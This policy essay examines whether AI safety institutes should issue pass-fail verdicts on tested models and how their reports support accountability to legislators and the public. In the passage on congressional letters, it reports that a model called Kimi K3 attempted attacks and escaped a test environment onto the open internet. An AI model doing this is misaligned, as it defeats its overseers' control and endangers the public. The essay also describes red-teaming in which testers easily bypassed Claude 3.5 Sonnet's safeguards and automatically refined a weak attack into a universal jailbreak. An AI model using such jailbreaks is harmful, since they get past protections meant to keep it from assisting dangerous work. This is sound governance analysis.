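*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Outsiders must be able to see what someone did (information), a competent body must be able to make that person justify it (debate), and that body must be able to impose consequences if it isn't satisfied (judgment). Test reports mostly provide information. A verdict would help with debate, because it is easier to demand a justification once an official body has said that something is wrong.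 However, a "fail" verdict alone would not let an institute impose consequences.

### Who has to answer to whom

Developers answer to the public for what they release. Suppose a hospital manager reads that testers bypassed a model's safeguards in most cases. She can't tell whether this is normal or the developer should have fixed it before release. If she complains, the developer can reply that other models have the same weakness and that it has further protections she doesn't know about, and both replies may be true. If the testers had judged the safeguards inadequate for public release, the developer would have to explain why it disagreed.

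The institutes answer to legislators, who need to know whether the testers' judgement is any good. Testers who publish only scores make few claims about danger that could prove wrong. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its simulated network Zero Energy, and it was clear by December that the prediction was wrong. Members of Parliament can now ask what UK AISI misjudged, but they can't ask the same about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the institutes never said how dangerous they thought that model was.

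Ministers answer to voters, who usually know less than the ministers do. If UK AISI privately told a minister that a model's score was alarming and the minister did nothing, voters would see only the score. By contrast, the letter that UK AISI's directors sent to the Prime Minister in November 2026 became public, so voters can ask him what he did about its warning on safety techniques. No comparable letter about a single model appears to be public. In the United States, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that officials should publicly explain their decisions on AI safety but are not doing so.

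### Testing without power over releases

On 17 May 2024, three days before UK AISI published its first results, the Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI testing with the approval of medicines under the heading "Testing without teeth". A drug company may help to design the trials, but a regulator sets the standards and decides whether the drug goes on sale. The think tank argued that AI testing works as if the drug company alone set the standards and nobody could refuse approval. It concluded that testing is only meaningful if the law gives someone the power to approve products before their release.

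The think tank also wanted the institute to be able to demand training data and documentation. Testers usually just send a model prompts and read its answers. If they don't know what the model learned from, they will have more trouble telling whether it has abilities their prompts haven't brought out. The think tank warned that such a system would be expensive, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that companies might have to pay fees or levies.

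Developers have repaired flaws that the institutes found, so it is an exaggeration to call testing meaningless without the power to block a release. The comparison with medicines also doesn't support a single verdict on each model. A drug regulator knows fairly well who will take a drug and for what, but a language model has too many uses for a tester to know this, so the think tank wanted tests in particular settings. It mainly criticized the institute's lack of power, and a more strongly worded report would not have satisfied it.

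In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (28 May 2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised UK AISI's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that it could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reports that the committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused pre-release access, contrary to what had been agreed at Bletchley Park. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted more testing of whether a model's outputs have "unacceptable consequences", as UKAuthority reported. For such testing, someone has to decide how many harmful outputs are unacceptable, as well as count them.

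Naming the companies that refuse would hold them to account without a verdict on any model. Voters and customers don't need technical knowledge to understand a refusal, and the company would have to explain itself. In its January 2025 response to the committee, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Such rules might have given UK AISI the power that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted it to have, but Rost found that no such law had passed by early 2026. In January 2026 the government still declined to say which developers had given UK AISI early access.

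### Readers who supply their own verdict

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, found the Sonnet report much more alarming than the institutes' wording suggests. It cited the model's skill with DNA and protein sequences and how easily its safeguards could be bypassed, and called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". It compared the situation to biologists offering terrorists free help designing a virus.

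The group argued that in any other industry, a company whose product failed key safety tests would have to recall it, delay the next version and invest more in safety. It expected ordinary users to find more ways around the safeguards than the testers had in their limited time. It also worried about other developers, because Anthropic had a reputation for being more careful than most. At a minimum, it wanted Congress to give the American institute a formal legal basis.

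However, the test had no pass mark, so Sonnet could not have failed it. The group also left out that the model did significantly worse than specialists on questions about cloning and laboratory protocols, which someone trying to make a virus would also need to understand. The group's point about the safeguards is harder to dismiss, because the institutes gave no reason to think such weak protection was acceptable.

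Other readers drew conclusions that the tests could not support. The business magazine Raconteur discussed the reports on Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together and described Sonnet's guardrails as "less robust". But the institutes had not tested o1's safeguards, so a company that chose o1 for this reason would have relied on a comparison the institutes had not made. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote that CAISI's research on DeepSeek helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". CAISI had warned that the models' shortcomings might pose a risk, but had not called the models unsafe.

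When testers decline to judge a model, they leave the judgement to people who know less about the tests. That is a good reason for testers to at least say how worrying they find each result. But Raconteur sensibly advised businesses to assess models themselves instead of trusting their suppliers, and businesses might have been less willing to do so if the government had said the models had passed.

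### Letters from Congress and a call for outside checks

Budd's main concern was that CAISI had stopped publishing reports. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and tests.

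Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He criticised CAISI for no longer publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asked what justified blocking the centre's reports and whether it would test future models for propaganda and censorship. His criticism implies that he wanted publication to resume, though he did not directly ask for this, and neither he nor Budd asked for verdicts.

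Khanna's letter shows that a legislator can use a report that has no verdict. He quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and added that the model had since escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. He then asked how the department planned to prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. An official "fail" would have sharpened the question, but publication was the more basic need, because without the report he would have had no finding to quote.

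Mingyan Liu criticizes the new secret regime in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank. Liu objects that under the June executive order the NSA director both sets the standards for covered models and decides which models meet them, and that outside experts cannot catch mistakes. This may overstate the director's control, since the Treasury secretary and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA also help develop the benchmark, though all three officials belong to the same administration.

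Liu proposes that research centres with long-term government funding, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies decide. These centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner with early access to new models. The extra step would take time and money, which Liu considers manageable.

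The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government that funds them. The benchmark would also remain classified, so voters couldn't check the result and would have to trust the assessors. Still, Liu's criticism shows that a verdict alone doesn't make anyone accountable, because outsiders know less about the secret designations than about the scores CAISI used to publish.

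### What the institutes already provide

Rost gives the institutes some credit. The paper rates six ways of governing AI on six dimensions, using a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. It rates UK AISI's accountability "adequate" because the institute publishes evaluation reports, answers to a parliamentary committee and lets anyone use its testing software, Inspect. Outsiders can use Inspect to run their own tests, which a verdict would not let them do. The FDA, the American drug regulator, gets "strong" for its oversight of medical devices that use AI because it publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of harmful incidents and can recall devices.

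But Rost also rates UK AISI as "failing" on corrigibility, which here means whether anyone outside the developer can correct or stop an AI system. That seems hard to reconcile with the "adequate" rating for accountability, because under Rost's own criteria accountability fails if nobody can impose consequences. The two ratings make sense if "adequate" describes how the institute answers to Parliament, not how developers answer to the institute. Rost rates the accountability of the developers' voluntary commitments as "failing".

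Rost acknowledges that another analyst might reasonably reach different ratings. The paper also finds that no British rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public if a developer refuses access, which matches the Commons committee's concern.

Another reply is that developers fix flaws that testers report privately. OpenAI repaired the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which also led to repairs. Anthropic says government testers built a system that automatically refined a weak attack into a universal jailbreak, which the company then used to strengthen its defences. A developer that expected a public "fail" might be less willing to share its list of known weaknesses.

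Private feedback can make models safer without making developers more accountable. The public learns about this feedback mainly from the companies, which have more reason to describe the advice they took than the advice they rejected. If testers reported twenty flaws and the developer fixed twelve, it could truthfully announce twelve fixes without mentioning the other eight flaws.

Defenders of the present reports can also argue that a crude label would mislead people more than a score would. In CAISI's jailbreak test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied 94 percent of the time and the American models 8 percent. If the limit had been 5 percent, all of them would have failed, and a buyer who saw only the labels would not know that one complied almost twelve times as often as the others.

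A pass-fail verdict could also weaken developers' incentive to improve. If a model passed only when testers found no universal jailbreak, the models UK AISI broke in minutes and the later ones that took it hours would all fail, and developers would get no credit for making attacks much slower. An institute could largely solve this by publishing the score beside the verdict, although newspapers would probably print only the verdict.

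### What followed the Sonnet report

The safeguard finding on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a good test of whether a missing verdict matters, because the finding was bad, public and about a named product. NIST states that Anthropic already had the findings when it released the model. After the institutes published their report, there was no sign that Anthropic withdrew the model or that any authority asked it to. The Center for AI Policy appealed to Congress, but the American institute still has no permanent basis in law.

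Anthropic's safeguards did improve, evidently with help from both institutes. The company let them attack its new classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025. In its account of this work, the company credits the testers' private feedback and doesn't mention the Sonnet report. Publishing the finding may also have influenced the company, for example by embarrassing its managers, but nobody outside the company can tell.

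Even if the institutes had written that the safeguards failed, Anthropic could have kept selling the model, because neither institute could have ordered a recall. Customers could have switched to another developer, but judging by UK AISI's results of May 2024, most competitors would probably have failed the same standard, so customers would have had no better option.

A "fail" might have had more effect before the release. If Anthropic had known in October that the two governments would publish one in November, it might have delayed the launch to strengthen the safeguards, or refused the test, which was voluntary. After the release, a government department could have used the verdict as a reason not to buy the model, and someone suing over harm could have cited it as an official finding that the protections were inadequate. Legislators who wanted to give the institutes more power would have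 had a simpler case.

In June 2026 an American export-control directive led to the suspension of two Anthropic models, though the government published no verdict. A public verdict on Sonnet, by contrast, would not have stopped anything by itself. The institutes' lack of power therefore probably mattered more for preventing harm than their choice of words did. The missing verdict still matters a great deal for explaining government decisions to the public.

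### Reports that say more without certifying

An institute could give readers more help without promising that a model is safe. The table compares five possible additions to a test report.

| Addition | What it needs | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A finding on whether the model crossed a threshold, with a level of confidence | A threshold that someone wrote down before the test, and enough testing to support the finding | Readers may ignore the stated confidence or treat "probably not crossed" as "safe" |
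| A list of what the institute withheld, with a general reason for each item | The same categories for every model | An unusual gap may point attackers to a dangerous model |
| A statement of whether the institute agrees with the developer's own conclusion | Access to the developer's evidence, and freedom to publish | The developer may refuse the next test |
| A published response from the developer | The developer's cooperation, or a note that it did not reply | The response may be advertising, or may reveal flaws that the developer has not yet repaired |
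| A structured safety argument from the developer, with the institute's review | A detailed written argument, and experts with time to check it | A long document may look convincing even if one step is weak |

Threshold findings would help legislators most, because they could compare the findings with later events. Suppose an institute states ten findings with 80 percent confidence each. If its confidence is justified and the findings are independent, about eight should turn out to be right. The chance that no more than five would be right is

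$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{10}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{10-k} \approx 0.03,$$

so a record of five out of ten would be good evidence that the institute is too sure of itself. Someone would have to settle each finding later, which is easier for "the model can do this" than for "it can't". The institute would also have to publish findings on enough models for a pattern to appear.

A list of withheld material would make missing results easier to interpret. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted on the day the Sonnet report was published that the report's biology results came only from the US institute. UK AISI gave no reason for withholding its own, and each possible reason would call for a different response from Parliament. To keep the list from giving attackers a hint, the institute could use the same broad categories in every report and withhold results in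 the most sensitive one even for harmless models.

A statement of agreement or disagreement would have been useful for GPT-6 Astra, because readers don't know whether UK AISI agreed with OpenAI that the problem of monitoring the model was tolerable. If the institute spoke up only when it disagreed, readers would take its silence as approval, so it would have to state "agree", "disagree" or "not assessed" for every model. It might choose "not assessed" whenever an honest answer would be awkward, but legislators could at least count how often it gave that answer.

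In a structured safety argument, the developer starts with a claim such as "these safeguards are good enough for this release" and breaks it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Anthropic did something like this in a 2025 report on its stricter safeguards. It described the threat it considered most important, in which attackers use a public universal jailbreak to get lasting guidance from the model. It then argued that its defences make such attacks much slower and harder, and that it can quickly fix many of the jailbreaks people find.

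This format shows a reviewer where to push. In a simplified version, Anthropic's argument might need four claims: attackers need the model's help for a long time, the classifiers interrupt most of their attempts, the company notices new jailbreaks, and it repairs them before anyone can do much harm. If a reviewer is 90 percent confident in each claim and they are independent, the confidence that all four are true is only

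$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

An institute could publish which of the four claims it found weakest without giving a verdict on the whole argument. The numbers would be rough guesses, and real claims are rarely independent. For example, a company that is slow to notice jailbreaks will probably be slow to fix them too.

A published response from the developer would be the easiest addition, since it needs no agreed threshold and no advance in testing science. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned in the Sonnet report that developers may have other protections, but nobody had to say which ones Anthropic used or whether they would have stopped the successful jailbreaks. In a response, Anthropic could have listed its protections in general terms, said which weaknesses it would fix and by when, and defended releasing the model in the meantime.
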